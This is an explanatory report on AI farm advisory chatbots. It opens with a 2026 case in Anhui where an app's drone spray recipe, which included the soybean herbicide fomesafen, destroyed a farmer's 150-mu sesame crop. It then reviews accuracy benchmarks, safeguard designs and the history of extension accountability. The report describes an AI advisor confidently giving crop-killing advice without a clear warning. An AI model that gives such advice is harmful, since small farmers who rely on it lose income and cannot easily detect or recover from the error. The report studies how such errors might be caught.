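# Who answers when an AI advisor's farming advice causes losses, and how bad advice could be detected

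## Who gives small farmers advice, and what changes when an AI does?

Agricultural advice helps a farmer decide what to plant, how to feed and protect the crop, and which inputs (seed, fertilizer, pesticide and other things bought to grow a crop) are worth the money. Small farmers have long got it from neighbours, extension services (usually public organisations that advise and train farmers) and input dealers (shops or agents that sell inputs and often advise on them). In the past few years, they have also begun to get it from AI advisors, which are chatbots, voice lines and apps that use AI to answer farmers' questions or diagnose crop problems. Wrong advice from any source can cost a small farmer a season's income. When the advice comes from an AI, it is less clear who should answer for the loss and how anyone would notice a mistake that recurs on thousands of farms.

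### A sesame field in Chuzhou

In August 2026, Chinese media reported that a farmer in Chuzhou, Anhui province, had lost his whole sesame crop after following a chatbot's spray recipe. The fullest account is 凤凰网安徽's *安徽67岁农民误信AI喷错除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), which carries reporting by Litchi News. The farmer, a 67-year-old named Wu, had been using the app for more than a year. He asked it about everything, including when to spray and fertilize, and found the answers fairly complete. At first he only half believed them, but over time he came to follow them without checking.

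On 10 July Wu asked the app about weeds in his rice paddy, according to Asia Business Daily's *Sesame Died Before the Weeds*. He then asked how to clear weeds and insects from his sesame in one go, and said he wanted to spray by drone. The app returned a plan for a hundred mu of sesame, with two herbicides (haloxyfop-P and fomesafen) and two insecticides (thiamethoxam and an emamectin compound). Wu mixed the chemicals and sprayed the entire field. A day later the weeds were dying, but the sesame was dying faster. The field covered 150 mu (10 hectares, or about 25 acres), and The Star's *AI pest control advice destroys farmer’s entire sesame crop* (2026) reports an estimated loss of 150,000 yuan.

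Some English coverage got the herbicide's name wrong. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese farmer kills 25 acres of crops* drew on a machine translation of a Taiwanese report and attributed the crop loss to "flusulfasulfaether", a name that matches no known herbicide. The herbicide in the Chinese articles is 氟磺胺草醚, which is fomesafen.

Fomesafen is a soybean herbicide. According to the Minnesota Department of Agriculture, it blocks an enzyme that plants need to make chlorophyll, which sets off a chain reaction that ruptures the plant's cell membranes. The damage appears quickly and stays close to where the droplets land. Soybeans tolerate the chemical, but most other broadleaf plants, including sesame, do not, and even a little drifting spray can leave dead patches on them. Farm technicians told Litchi News that growers of some other crops do use fomesafen, but only by aiming it at the weeds. The recipe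 therefore got both the chemical and the method wrong, since a drone spraying the whole field also sprays the crop.

Nobody has established how the app arrived at this plan. One plausible explanation is that it carried over a herbicide combination used on soybeans. Haloxyfop-P kills grasses and fomesafen kills broadleaf weeds, so the pair makes sense in a crop that survives both. When Wu later asked what had gone wrong, the app named fomesafen as the cause, so it had the relevant facts at least by then.

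The chat window had a small warning at the top that AI output may contain errors and needs checking. Wu said he had never noticed it, and that a one-sentence warning in the plan itself would have stopped him. The company's customer service replied that the software has no knowledge base of its own and combines public information from the internet. They said staff would look for the web page the answer came from, and that they had logged his loss to pass it on. The case had gone no further by 9 August, according to IT之家's *67岁农民大伯误信AI推荐除草剂，150亩芝麻苗一夜枯萎* (2026), and there has been no report of compensation since.

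Even the app's identity is uncertain. A social media post by 百姓关注, *农户照搬AI方案致百亩芝麻一夜枯萎* (2026), says it was Doubao, a chatbot from the Chinese technology company ByteDance. *Incident 1654* in the AI Incident Database, a public record of harms linked to AI, lists the product and model as not publicly confirmed.

Nearly all of this coverage goes back to one outlet, and no laboratory analysis of the dead plants has appeared. The central claim is still fairly secure, because a reporter read the chat log, the chemical has the effects the technicians described, and the timing fits a fast contact herbicide. But Wu is less typical than he appears in the headlines. Ten hectares is a large farm in China, where most holdings are under one hectare. If a grower with a tenth of his land had lost everything, journalists might never have heard about it.

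### Whom farmers asked before

After the sesame died, a local pesticide shop told Litchi News that fomesafen was for soybeans and should not be used on sesame. Anhui also runs a public farm hotline, 12316, where technicians answer questions about crop disease, pesticides and fertilizer. Township extension stations have staff who can visit the field, according to 百姓关注. Wu could have asked a shop or the public advisers, but for a year he had found the app more convenient.

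Many small farmers have access to much less advice. The traditional extension service works through field agents who visit villages, run demonstration plots and pass on recommendations from research institutes. An agent can look at the plant and ask about last year's crop. But one agent may have to cover many households, and most of them rarely see anyone. India's national statistical office asked farm households in 2003 where they got information on modern farming methods. About 6% had used a government extension worker, 13% an input dealer and 17% other, more progressive farmers. About 60% had used no source. In the office's 2012–13 survey, about 59% of agricultural households still got no technical advice from anyone.

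These figures are old, and cheap smartphones have arrived since. But they show that for most of those households, the alternative to an AI advisor was no advisor at all, and for many of the rest it was a shopkeeper.

Farmers have practical reasons to ask a dealer for advice. They have to go to the shop anyway, and the dealer is available when a pest appears, has the product on the shelf and may sell it on credit until harvest. Dealers also face consequences for bad advice that an app's operator does not, because a customer whose crop died will come back to complain or tell the neighbours. But the dealer earns money when the farmer buys something and usually earns nothing from advising them to wait a week.

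### One question, from the phone to the harvest

Suppose a rice grower in the Indian state of Bihar records a voice message asking what to put on her paddy because its leaves are turning yellow. Yellow leaves can mean a shortage of nitrogen or zinc, standing water, or a virus that leafhoppers carry. The two shortages need different products from the shop, but if the cause is standing water, she needs to drain the field and doesn't have to buy anything.

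Software first turns the farmer's speech into text and often translates the text into English. The deployer (the ministry, company or charity that offers the AI advisor to farmers, often using another firm's model) chooses this software but seldom builds it. Mistakes at this stage are hard to catch later. If the transcript has the wrong crop or the wrong local name for a pest, the farmer can get a good answer to the wrong question even if every later step works correctly.

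Next comes retrieval. A dedicated farm advisor usually holds a library of documents, which software has cut into short passages. It converts each passage into a long list of numbers, a vector, that captures roughly what the passage is about. The farmer's question becomes a vector too, and the program ranks the passages by how closely they point in the same direction. A common measure is the cosine of the angle between the question *q* and a passage *d*:

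similarity = (*q* · *d*) / (|*q*| |*d*|)

The score is close to 1 when the two are about the same thing, whether or not the passage is true, current or safe to apply. A page on killing weeds in soybeans would score high for a question about killing weeds in sesame, even though the difference in crop is what matters.

The content owner and the deployer share control here. The content owner, typically a research institute or an agriculture ministry, wrote the recommendations and decides when to revise them. The deployer decides which documents to add to the library and whether to remove old ones, such as a pesticide list from the last decade.

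The program then sends the best passages and the question to a language model, which writes the answer. The model's developer trained it and can replace it with a new version, sometimes without the deployer having much say. The deployer writes the standing instructions that go with every question, which can require the system to ask about standing water before it suggests a fertilizer, or to refuse to name brands. If the retrieved passages don't fully answer the question, the model may draw on its general training, and the farmer cannot tell which sentences came from the passages and which from the training.

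The system translates its answer back into the farmer's language and may deliver it in a synthetic voice. In some programmes, a field agent (an extension worker or village volunteer) reads the answer to the farmer. The agent can catch a bad answer, but can also make the farmer more likely to trust it because it comes from someone they know.

Then she goes to the shop. The dealer may not stock the recommended product and may offer something similar, or may disagree with the diagnosis. She may only be able to afford half the dose. Rain, insects, the price at harvest and her own decisions about weeding and water also affect the result. The problem of attribution is working out how much of that result the advice caused.

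In Chuzhou much of this chain was missing. No ministry or charity was involved between Wu and the software company, and the company said no institute had supplied the content. It came from a web page that the company still had to find. Someone must also have sold Wu a soybean herbicide, but the Litchi News text leaves out who that was and whether the seller asked what crop it was for, which might have saved the field.

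### How many farmers already use these systems

FarmerChat, one of the best-known dedicated advisors, belongs to Digital Green, a non-profit known for training videos in which local farmers demonstrate a practice to their neighbours. Much as in the Bihar example, farmers and extension workers ask questions by text or voice, the software searches a curated library, and a language model writes the reply. In *Farmer.Chat* (2024), Namita Singh and colleagues reported that the system had reached more than 15,000 farmers in four countries and answered over 300,000 questions. These early figures average about 20 questions per farmer, which suggests that people came back.

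India's government is working on a much larger scale. Finance minister Nirmala Sitharaman announced Bharat-VISTAAR, a multilingual AI tool, in her February 2026 budget speech. The tool combines AgriStack, the government's digital records of farmers, land and crops, with the practices recommended by the Indian Council of Agricultural Research. In the chain above, the state is both deployer and content owner. The potential audience is very large, since India's 2015–16 agricultural census counted about 146 million farm holdings, 86% of them smaller than two hectares.

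But the AI advisor that reaches the most farmers may well be one that nobody designed for farming. 财通社's *4亿人都在用的豆包，今天成了全网最大的笑话* (2026) reports that Doubao had 382.3 million monthly users in June 2026. The number who farm is unknown, but if one in a hundred users asks about crops, that is nearly four million people, about 250 times FarmerChat's 2024 count. They would get farm advice from a product with no agronomist behind it, under a user agreement that makes them responsible for how they use the answers. How far such a clause is enforceable depends on liability law.

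Scale also affects how many farmers a mistake reaches. A dealer who misunderstands a herbicide misleads the customers of one shop, and the dealer in the next town may have it right. An error in an AI model, or in a document it uses to advise many farmers, can affect everyone who asks the same kind of question. This is systematic error, a mistake repeated across many farmers because it comes from the advisor's sources or design. Scale also makes vendor capture easier, in which advice shifts towards a seller's interest and away from the farmer's. A seller needs a sales force to win over ten thousand shopkeepers but might capture a single AI advisor with one contract or a few well-placed documents.

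AI advisors do have one advantage over people here, because they leave a record. What a dealer said in June is hard to prove in September. Wu could show a reporter the plan, the date and the list of chemicals, and without the log his story would have been far easier to dismiss. A deployer holds such logs for all its users, so it could search them for every farmer who got the same bad recipe. No human advisory service has had a comparable record. But the deployer may not search the logs or let anyone else do so.

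### Accountability and bargaining power

Accountability means a duty to explain one's conduct to someone who can judge it and impose consequences. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), by the political scientist Mark Bovens, gives a fuller definition. A company that publishes its error rate is being open, but it is not accountable for that rate unless someone can impose consequences.

Wu got very little by this standard. The company gave a reporter a partial explanation, that its answers come from public web pages, and promised to look into the rest. The reporter could embarrass the company but couldn't order it to do anything. The only recorded consequence is an entry in a customer service system.

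A user has low bargaining power if they cannot negotiate terms, easily switch advisers, absorb a loss or afford to bring a claim. These problems usually occur together and make each other worse. A large estate that gets bad advice can hire another agronomist, survive the season and send a lawyer's letter, and its advisers know this when they write the advice. A household farming one hectare accepts the terms with a tap. If its crop fails, it may have to borrow to plant again, and a lawsuit could easily cost more than the harvest was worth. Advisers therefore have little to fear from any one of these users, even if there are many of them.

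Wu fits only part of this description. He could have called a free hotline, and his farm was big enough to attract attention, but a year of decent answers had left him no reason to look elsewhere. Telling farmers to double-check everything is a weak remedy for the same reason. Checking every answer would also cancel out what the advisor saves them, and the farmers who most need an AI advisor have nobody to check it against.

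### Sudden harm and hidden harm

The Chuzhou loss was dreadful for Wu, but it was about as easy to detect as such losses get. The crop was green one day and dying the next, there was only one new event to blame, and the chemical had a known effect. Farmers will usually notice sudden, visible harm like this without any special monitoring.

Most bad advice probably does harm that is less dramatic and harder to notice. An advisor might suggest a seed variety that yields slightly less than the best one available, a planting date a week too late, or a spray that the pest numbers did not justify. The farmer still harvests a crop, and nothing looks wrong. In the last case the yield may even be good, and the only harm is the money spent on the spray.

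Wu's loss works out at 1,000 yuan per mu. Suppose an advisor's repeated errors cost farmers 3% of a crop of that value, or 30 yuan per mu. A farmer with one hectare, which is 15 mu, would lose 450 yuan a season. No farmer could spot that loss by eye, because an ordinary difference in rainfall between two years can change a harvest by far more. Across 100,000 such farmers, the loss would be 45 million yuan a season, or 300 times what Wu lost, and it would recur the next year. The 3% is only an assumption, but with other figures too, a small error repeated across many users can cause a larger total loss than a good many ruined fields, without producing a single complaint.

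Hidden harm also distorts the evidence farmers base their trust on. Wu judged the app by a year in which nothing went badly wrong. That is reasonable evidence that the app had not been killing his crops, but it gives almost no indication of whether he had been using 10% too much fertilizer, because an overfertilized field can look very healthy.

One event can cause both kinds of harm. Fomesafen persists in soil for 63 to 527 days, according to the Minnesota Department of Agriculture, and can injure a later crop of maize, canola or sunflowers, especially after a high dose or a late application. If Wu replanted with one of these crops and it came up sparsely, he might well blame the seed or the weather rather than the herbicide.

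## How often is AI crop advice wrong, and what do the tests miss?

Published scores for AI crop advice range from below 20% to above 95%. Much of that spread comes from differences in what testers counted as a good answer. An answer can be free of false statements but leave out the dose, or suit a farm in another country rather than the user's. The table lists the main ways an answer can fail.

| Failure | Example | What a grader needs to catch it |
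|---|---|---|
| Invented fact | A waiting period before harvest that no source gives | The source documents |
| Wrong dose or unit | Millilitres per litre instead of millilitres per tank | The product label |
| Banned, unregistered or unsuitable product | Fomesafen on sesame | The current national register and label |
| Misdiagnosis | Zinc for leaves that are yellow from standing water | The plant, a good photo or follow-up questions |
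| Right advice for another region | A Kenyan spray schedule for rice in Bihar | Local knowledge |
| Advice too vague to use | "Apply a suitable fungicide" | A judgement on whether the farmer could act on it |
| Speech or translation error | A transcript that names the wrong crop | The original recording |

None of the tests below covers all seven. Most start from typed text, so they miss errors that software makes when transcribing a farmer's speech.

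### From the 2023 critique to the newest models

*Large language models and agricultural extension services* (Tzachor, Devare, Richards and colleagues, 2023) tested ChatGPT as an adviser to Nigerian cassava farmers. Accounts of the results differ. Reichman University's *GPT's inaccuracies in agriculture could lead to crop losses and food crises* (2024) reports that ChatGPT got the timing of a herbicide wrong in a way that would damage the cassava, and gave ambiguous pesticide advice on the fall armyworm, a major maize pest. *Can we trust AI to generate agricultural extension advisories?*, by Koo, Devare and King, is milder, although Devare also co-wrote the study. It describes the weed-control answers as "not technically inaccurate" but too generic, or dependent on products that small farmers might not be able to afford. Neither account gives an error rate, and the models tested (GPT-3.5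 and GPT-4) are long out of date.

Later models know far more agronomy. The best evidence is AI AgriBench, a test that a University of Illinois centre released in January 2026. More than 20 agronomy professionals reviewed nearly a thousand questions and answers drawn from US extension publications and kept 416, according to the Center for Digital Agriculture's *Building Trust in AI Agronomy Through Transparent Benchmarking* (2026). Three AI models then score each chatbot's answer from 0 to 100 against the reference answer. The chatbots included GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4.1 Opus. The project's technical post, *AI-AgriBench*, reports that several systems scored above 95% for accuracy and over half scored above 90%. Scores were similar on 146 questions from documents published after September 2024, so the models were probably not just reciting text from their training.

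Newer models have replaced all of these, but the older ones scored so close to the maximum that the same test could hardly show whether the newer ones are better. The scores are also averages, so a mean of 95 could come from answers that are all slightly imperfect, or from 19 perfect answers and one that would kill the crop.

*Battle of the Bots*, a March 2026 test by the US weed-management project GROW, produced a very different result. Four weed scientists put 24 questions to ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Google Gemini and ExtensionBot, a non-profit chatbot that draws on extension material. ChatGPT scored highest, at 60%, and the others scored between 51% and 56%. On reading herbicide labels, the three commercial chatbots scored 19% to 33% and ExtensionBot scored 43%.

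The scientists gave three points for an excellent answer, two for good, one for fair and none for poor, so a chatbot with only good answers would score 67%. ChatGPT's score therefore does not mean that 40% of its answers were false. Most of the marks lost on label questions were for omissions. Asked whether the herbicide clethodim can control grass in alfalfa, all four chatbots correctly answered yes but left out important caveats, such as which grasses it does not kill and which products weaken it when mixed in the same tank. Other answers were wrong. For example, DeepSeek recommended metribuzin against atrazine-resistant pigweed, although the two herbicides attack the same process in the plant and resistance to one can carry over to the other.

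The choice of questions explains much of the remaining gap. AI AgriBench leaves out the choice of seed and input products, so its scores don't measure whether a chatbot favours a seller. Bayer's crop division and John Deere belong to the consortium behind it. The benchmark's builders told the AI that drafted the questions to avoid references to particular regions. They then discarded vague or incomplete questions and kept only the question-and-answer pairs that every reviewer had rated good. These are sensible ways to build a clean exam, but they remove the local, incomplete and disputed questions that an advisor is most likely to get wrong.

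Location also mattered in a smaller test, described in Penn State Extension's *Should I Trust AI for Farm Decisions?* (2026). Leah Fronk and her colleague Jim Ladlee asked eight AI platforms ten questions about cucumbers. The free version of Gemini and Grok 3 did relatively well, while some others gave answers that could have done harm under Pennsylvania conditions. The test was informal, and Fronk rated the answers against her own recommendations. Vegetable Growers News (2026) reports that the two do not yet completely trust such tools for choosing a pesticide or its rate, but do recommend them for identifying diseases from photos.

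That second recommendation may be too generous. AIFARMS (2025), a US research institute for AI in farming, reported that even the most advanced models of 2025 struggled to stay accurate in tests that combine photos with conversations over several turns. Naming a disease from one clear picture is easier than working out which questions to ask about a sick plant.

### When the farmer needs an exact dose

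General agronomy is of limited use to someone who needs to know which product to buy and how much. *KrishokChat* (Reza, Nimi and Shahid, 2026) tested AI models on specific treatment advice in Bengali, using questions built from 284 government publications. It counted a treatment as correct only if the chemical, dose and unit all matched the source. Without looking anything up, the best model, Google's Gemini-2.5-FL, was correct on 43.64% of questions, and two small open models were correct on 12% to 13%.

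Even when each model was given the passage that contained the answer, as a perfect document search would provide, the best score rose only to 54%. Between 4% and 7% of answers still contained chemical advice that the passage did not support, and many others left something out. Good source documents therefore do not by themselves make an advisor safe. The marking was strict, so a farmer might find the models better than their scores suggest, and none of the six was among the strongest of 2026. However, a deployer with many users and little money might choose cheap models like these.

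Digital Green, the non-profit behind FarmerChat, tested whether extra training helps. Singh, Ganesh and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning and Evaluating Conversational AI for Agricultural Advisory*, broke expert-approved answers to farmers' questions from Bihar into single facts, such as one dose of urea at one date. They trained models on most of these and kept 1,197 questions for the test. For each answer they calculated two shares:

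recall = matching facts / all facts on the experts' list

precision = matching facts / all facts in the model's answer

Before the training, GPT-4o Mini had a recall of 26.2%, so it left out about three quarters of what the experts considered relevant. Training raised recall to 50.3%, but precision fell from 64.3% to 53.3%. Low precision overstates the errors, because a true statement that the experts didn't list counts as an error. High precision can also mislead. Llama 3 8B, a small open model, reached 94.2% precision because it gave so little advice, with a recall of only 13.4%.

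Singh and colleagues also checked answers to 200 pesticide questions for direct contradictions of expert advice. They found contradictions in 3.2% of answers from the untrained models and 1.4% of answers from trained models whose output a second model had rewritten for farmers. The difference, about six answers versus three, could easily be chance. Doses more than twice the recommended amount appeared at most twice in any condition. Four agronomists, who did not know which model had written which answer, preferred the trained version in 203 of 308 comparisons, though they could not call a tie or reject both. The training probably makes answers more useful, but the evidence that it makes them safer is thin, and all of it comes from an organisation testing its own technology on older-generation models.

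### Blocking a risky answer

A deployer can put checks around a language model in case it gets a dose wrong even when given the right page. *KrishokTech* (Reza, Maria and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with such checks, built for Bangladesh.

Before the program searches its documents, it uses fixed rules to catch dangerous requests. It refers questions about the herbicide paraquat to a farm call centre and answers messages about poisoning with the national emergency number. If a farmer asks for a treatment without naming a crop, the program asks which crop it is. If the farmer writes about potatoes but sends a photo of a rice leaf, it withholds chemical advice until the farmer chooses one of the two crops. It then searches only documents about that crop, and a language model drafts an answer. Finally, a checker deletes any sentence with a dose that is unsupported by the retrieved passages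 or outside the official range.

The crop restriction addresses the kind of mix-up that may have killed the sesame in Chuzhou. An unrestricted search returned at least one passage about a different crop in the top five results for 146 of 400 test questions. The restriction and a filter cut this to zero, as measured by the filter's own list of crop names. When the team read 30 of the result lists, four still contained crops missing from that list. The filter did not improve diagnosis. In a check of 120 questions, the top five passages covered the right disease for only 20, with or without the filter.

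Many Bangladeshis type Bengali in Latin letters, with no fixed spelling. The team wrote 85 dangerous requests in this style or in indirect wording, and a filter that recognised only formal terms stopped just one. After the team added common variants, the filter stopped all 85. Farmers will use spellings the team did not think of, so it will probably stop a smaller share in real use.

Reza and colleagues tested the dose checker by inserting 118 errors into good answers, and it caught 114. In a larger test it caught 296 of 350. It found every overdose and underdose, but only 85% of wrong chemicals, 73% of wrong units and 65% of invented waiting periods between spraying and harvest. A wrong unit can be as harmful as a wrong number, since writing kilograms instead of grams multiplies a dose by a thousand.

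These checks mean that farmers sometimes get less help. Of 200 real treatment questions, 30 named no crop, so the system replied with a question instead of an answer. The farmer then has to send one more message, which seems reasonable. The first filter sent nine of the 200 to the call centre. Eight of these were outside the system's scope, such as questions about livestock or training, and one was harmless but wrongly flagged as dangerous. A referral helps only if someone at the call centre answers. When the checker deletes a dose, the farmer still has to find out how much to apply, perhaps from the dealer. The system covers only six crop groups, and when it runs without an internet connection, it takes about 24 seconds to generate an answer on an ordinary processor.

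Shortening an answer to fit in a text message can remove the chemical's name or the dose. Among 100 long answers with a dose, 67 also named a chemical that the scoring program recognised. Cutting the text off at 160 characters kept both the chemical and the dose in 14 of them. A program built to shorten answers kept both in 61.

### Sending the answer to a person

*Pezego-HITL* (Li, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) describes a human-in-the-loop (HITL) system in Ghana that looks up pesticides in a database of registered products, drafts advice, checks the draft against the rules and passes it to a local extension officer, who can approve or edit it.

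The first test used 1,240 simulated pest reports, without officers, and a small model, GPT-5.4-nano. The model alone followed all the pesticide rules in 62% of cases. An ordinary document search raised this to 71%, database lookups to 83%, an automatic critique to 89%, and the full system to 94%. The lookups gave the largest gain because they can check whether a product is registered for this crop at this growth stage, which a text search cannot do. The full system still broke at least one rule in about 74 of the 1,240 answers. An AI judge marked the answers. In a comparison with officers' decisions, it had caught 16 of the 19 reports that needed a substantive correction.

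Officers reviewed 135 reports during training sessions, corrected those 19 and accepted the other 116. Sixteen of the 19 corrections concerned the choice of pesticide or the dose, and often added a locally sold brand or the amount for a knapsack sprayer. Much of the corrected advice was therefore too vague to use. Acceptance is weaker evidence that advice was correct, since a busy officer may approve a plausible draft, and nobody tracked the results through to harvest.

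Human review takes officers' time, and each officer in the pilot supported about 1,481 farmers on average. The system saves work by storing approved answers and reusing them when the crop, pest and growth stage match, which it did in about 60% of the simulated cases. If each farmer sent one report a month and the other 40% needed a fresh check, an officer would have about 600 drafts to read, which would take 50 hours a month at five minutes each. Li and colleagues report that 95% of simulated answers were ready within 12.9 seconds, but that excludes the wait for an officer, and a caterpillar outbreak may not leave much time.

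Reusing approved answers also creates a risk. If an officer approves a bad answer, the system can send it to every later farmer with a matching report, without anyone checking it again. And farmers in the pilot said they trusted advice more when they knew an officer had checked it.

### What a perfect score can prove

An advisor that gets 1% of answers wrong would still pass a deployer's 300-question test without an error about one time in twenty. If the true chance of a wrong answer is *p*, the probability of answering *n* questions without an error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which in this case is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%.

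Statisticians turn this into the rule of three. If a tester finds no errors in *n* questions, they can be 95% confident that the true error rate is below about 3/*n*. The rule comes from setting (1 − *p*)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for the error rate *p*, using the fact that the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3. For 300 questions the limit is 1%, so an advisor that answers 10,000 questions a day could still give up to 100 bad answers a day. Lowering that limit to ten a day would take 3,000 test questions without an error.

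Under the rule, a small test can rule out only high failure rates. KrishokTech's check for a missing crop name worked on all 30 questions that lacked one, but its failure rate could still be as high as 10%, though it may be far lower.

The calculation also assumes that the test questions are a random sample of what farmers ask and that the graders catch every error. If only six of the 300 questions concern herbicides, a perfect score is still consistent with an error rate of up to 39% on herbicides. A deployer worried about ruined fields should therefore make pesticide questions a much larger share of the test than they are of real traffic. Errors also aren't spread evenly across users. The 100 bad answers could all go to growers of one minor crop, who would get the same wrong advice every day.

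A good test result also applies only to the model version tested. The Extension Foundation's *Independent evaluation*, a page that promotes the foundation's own tool, describes a test by researchers in Texas and Oklahoma. They asked three OpenAI models the same question about how many animals a pasture can support, 1,000 times each. Accuracy ranged from 0.2% to 99.8% depending on the version. An update that a deployer did not ask for could therefore make a reliable answer consistently wrong.

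### Right answers that lose money

Following advice pays only if the extra crop is worth more than the cost. Suppose a farmer with a $400 crop has a mild pest attack, and the advisor correctly identifies the insect and recommends a registered product at the right dose. If spraying costs $30, including labour, and saves 5% of the crop, worth $20, the farmer loses $10 by following the advice. A grader checking the advice against the product label would still give it full marks.

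Risk makes this worse for poor farmers. If $60 of fertilizer adds $100 to the harvest in three years out of four and nothing in a drought year, it nets an average of $15 a year. But a farmer who bought it on credit could owe $60 in the drought year with no crop to sell.

Some field evidence suggests that good agronomy does not always bring good returns. *Can AI Improve Farm Decision-Making?* (Walters, 2026) describes a Nebraska farm management contest in which researchers ran one plot on ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. The plot's yield was in the top third of all entrants, but it used irrigation water less efficiently than average and was not among the most profitable. Neither the yield nor the profit was entirely due to ChatGPT's advice, because the researchers overrode some of its recommendations and people made the simple grain sales that held back returns.

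Small farmers face obstacles that a Nebraska contest does not include. FarmerChat's users sometimes cannot get the exact input it recommends, according to Rural 21's *Testing AI advisory services*, and a substitute may need a different dose. Some farmers never reach the advice, and *Beyond the model*, from the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI), describes an app whose users had trouble finding the button that changes the language.

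The answer key can be wrong too. KrishokChat's correct answers came from government publications, and AI AgriBench's came from US extension publications. If an official fertilizer rate is too high for the local soil, an advisor that repeats it scores higher than one that gives a better rate. KrishokTech's checker would delete the better rate if it fell outside the official range. Official advice can stay wrong for years, and adding more questions marked against the same documents would not reveal the mistake.

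## Why were public advisory services so seldom held to their results?

Farm advice works if the farmers who follow it end up better off. Governments have run extension services for decades, but officials seldom knew how the advice had affected harvests or incomes. They were more likely to know how many agents they employed and how much those agents had cost.

The standard explanation is that public advisory services were seldom held to their results largely because there was little evidence about those results. It comes from Feder, Willett and Zijp (1999), in the World Bank working paper *Agricultural extension*, and Anderson and Feder (2004) developed it further in *Agricultural Extension*. An AI advisor produces far more evidence than a village agent did, so their argument is a good guide to what that evidence could change.

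### From unknown results to visit counts

Feder and colleagues listed six difficulties that extension services share. They have to reach huge numbers of scattered farmers, and they depend on policies outside their control, such as credit and prices. Their links to research are weak, governments load them with other duties, and their funding is unstable. Finally, cause and effect are hard to trace, which undermines both accountability and political support. Anderson and Feder's later version of the list has eight difficulties because it treats tracing cause and effect, accountability and political support as separate problems, which makes it easier to see how each leads to the next.

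The first problem is that it is hard to tell how much advice affected a harvest, and this is as hard for an extension agent's visit as for a chatbot's answer. Gautam's evaluation of Kenya's extension service, *Agricultural Extension* (2000), gives an example from national maize yields between 1970 and 1989. Yields grew by 6.3% a year before Kenya reorganised the service in 1982 and by 5% a year afterwards. This slowdown was statistically significant, but not after Gautam allowed for rainfall.

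If nobody can show what the advice achieved, managers judge the service by budgets spent, staff numbers and other figures that are easy to collect, according to Anderson and Feder. An agent who works out why a farmer's beans are dying then gets no more credit than one who visits and repeats last month's message, so agents have little reason to learn anything new. They drift towards work that supervisors can count, such as loan applications, or that pays extra, such as promoting inputs on commission.

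Farmers saw the agent's work at first hand and could at least partly judge it, but they had not hired the agent and could not impose consequences such as dismissal. The ministry had that power but could not judge the work.

A shortage of money makes the problem worse. Ministers can't point to better advice as they can to a new bridge, so extension does badly when ministries compete for funds. Salaries are hard to cut, so services cut travel instead, and agents see fewer farmers. By the late 1990s, salaries took up about 80% of the Kenyan extension service's operating budget.

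Lack of evidence also protected extension services from their critics, because failure was as hard to prove as success. Anderson and Feder suggest this helps explain why development agencies kept funding extension, spending about $10 billion on it over five decades.

This argument is based on incentives rather than measurement, and it may overstate the importance of attribution. Farmers who pay for advice don't need statistics to stop paying for it. Anderson and Feder accept this, and consider the accountability problem solved where small groups of farmers hire their own adviser. But poorer farmers buy less advice, partly because they find it harder to judge its value in advance.

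### Training and visit

The World Bank's main attempt to repair public extension was the training-and-visit system, which it promoted in more than 70 countries between 1975 and 1995. Kenya tried it in two districts in 1982 and extended it to about 90% of its arable land within a few years. Each agent divided the local farm families into eight groups and was meant to visit four one week and the other four the next. About one farmer in ten served as a contact farmer, who received the advice directly and was supposed to pass it on. Every two weeks, the agent spent a day learning the advice to give over the next two.

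One purpose of the timetable was to hold agents accountable. A supervisor knew which village an agent should be in on a given day and could go and check. But the timetable did not show whether the advice was good, and Gautam found that the service tracked the number of visits, not their quality. Fortnightly visits also required more new advice than researchers could supply. When the specialists who trained the agents cut back their sessions, most explained that there was "nothing new to say".

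Many of the planned visits never took place. In Gautam's 1997 survey, only 2% of farmers, and 7% of contact farmers, regularly met an agent at least once a month in their own or a neighbour's field. The figures from a 1990 survey were almost identical, yet 48% of farmers in that survey said they had received extension advice since the new system began, compared with 6% before it. Both results can be true because a single conversation in several years counted as receiving advice, but a minister who saw only the 48% figure would have thought the service had been transformed.

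Even the simplest counts were unreliable. National figures implied about 500 farms per agent, while the districts' own data implied about 1,100.

According to Anderson and Feder, the training and visit system cost 25% to 40% more than the systems it replaced. An early study in the Indian state of Haryana found higher yields three years after the system began, but studies in Pakistan and Kenya found no significant effect over a longer period. The system collapsed in many countries when World Bank funding ended.

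### The dispute over Kenya

Two parts of the World Bank reached opposite conclusions about the project in Kenya. The Bank's technical department for Africa, which had supported the project, did the first evaluation, using a 1990 survey of 676 farm households in seven districts. *The Impact of T&V Extension in Africa* (Bindlish and Evenson, 1997) reported an estimated return of more than 100% on additional spending under training and visit, equivalent to money more than doubling in a year. The estimate for the older service in 1981–82 was 28%.

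To get these figures, Bindlish and Evenson related each farm's crop output to what went into it. In simplified form, their model was:

log(output) = *a* + *b* × log(inputs) + *c* × extension + *d* × (land, weather, farmer) + error

They measured extension by the number of agents per farm family, added up over several years because advice takes time to spread. If *c* is positive, farms in areas with more agents produce more than their land, labour and other inputs would predict. Comparing the value of that extra output with the cost of the agents gives the rate of return.

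If governments send agents to the best farmland, a study can mistake the effect of good soil for the effect of advice. Bindlish and Evenson ran a statistical test for this bias. Correcting for it slightly raised their estimates, but they still called the possibility of bias real. They were also cautious about the jump from 28% to over 100%, and did not claim that the new system caused all of it. The 1981–82 data covered few inputs, so they had to fit a separate model to each period.

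Gautam and Anderson (1999) reanalyzed the same data in *Reconsidering the evidence on returns to T&V extension in Kenya*. They corrected several data-processing and measurement errors, which made the results less robust. (Bindlish and Evenson had already thanked Gautam for finding an error in their measure of agents per farmer, but thought correcting it made little economic difference.) Gautam and Anderson then added regional effects, which in the model above means giving each region its own value of *a*. With these included, they could no longer establish a positive return and could not reject the hypothesis that training and visit had no impact between 1982 and 1990.

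Accounting for regional effects can remove an apparent link between advisory agents and yields. Suppose a wet district has one agent per 500 farms and harvests two tonnes per hectare, while a dry district has one agent per 1,000 farms and harvests one tonne. In the pooled data, twice as many agents per farm go with twice the yield. Giving each district its own baseline limits the comparison to farms in the same district. If villages with more agents do no better than others nearby, the apparent effect disappears.

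Allowing for regional effects can also hide a real benefit. If the number of agents varies mainly between districts, giving each district its own baseline removes most of the evidence of whether the advice worked. Gautam and Anderson could not explain the strong regional differences and thought that repeated data on the same households would help.

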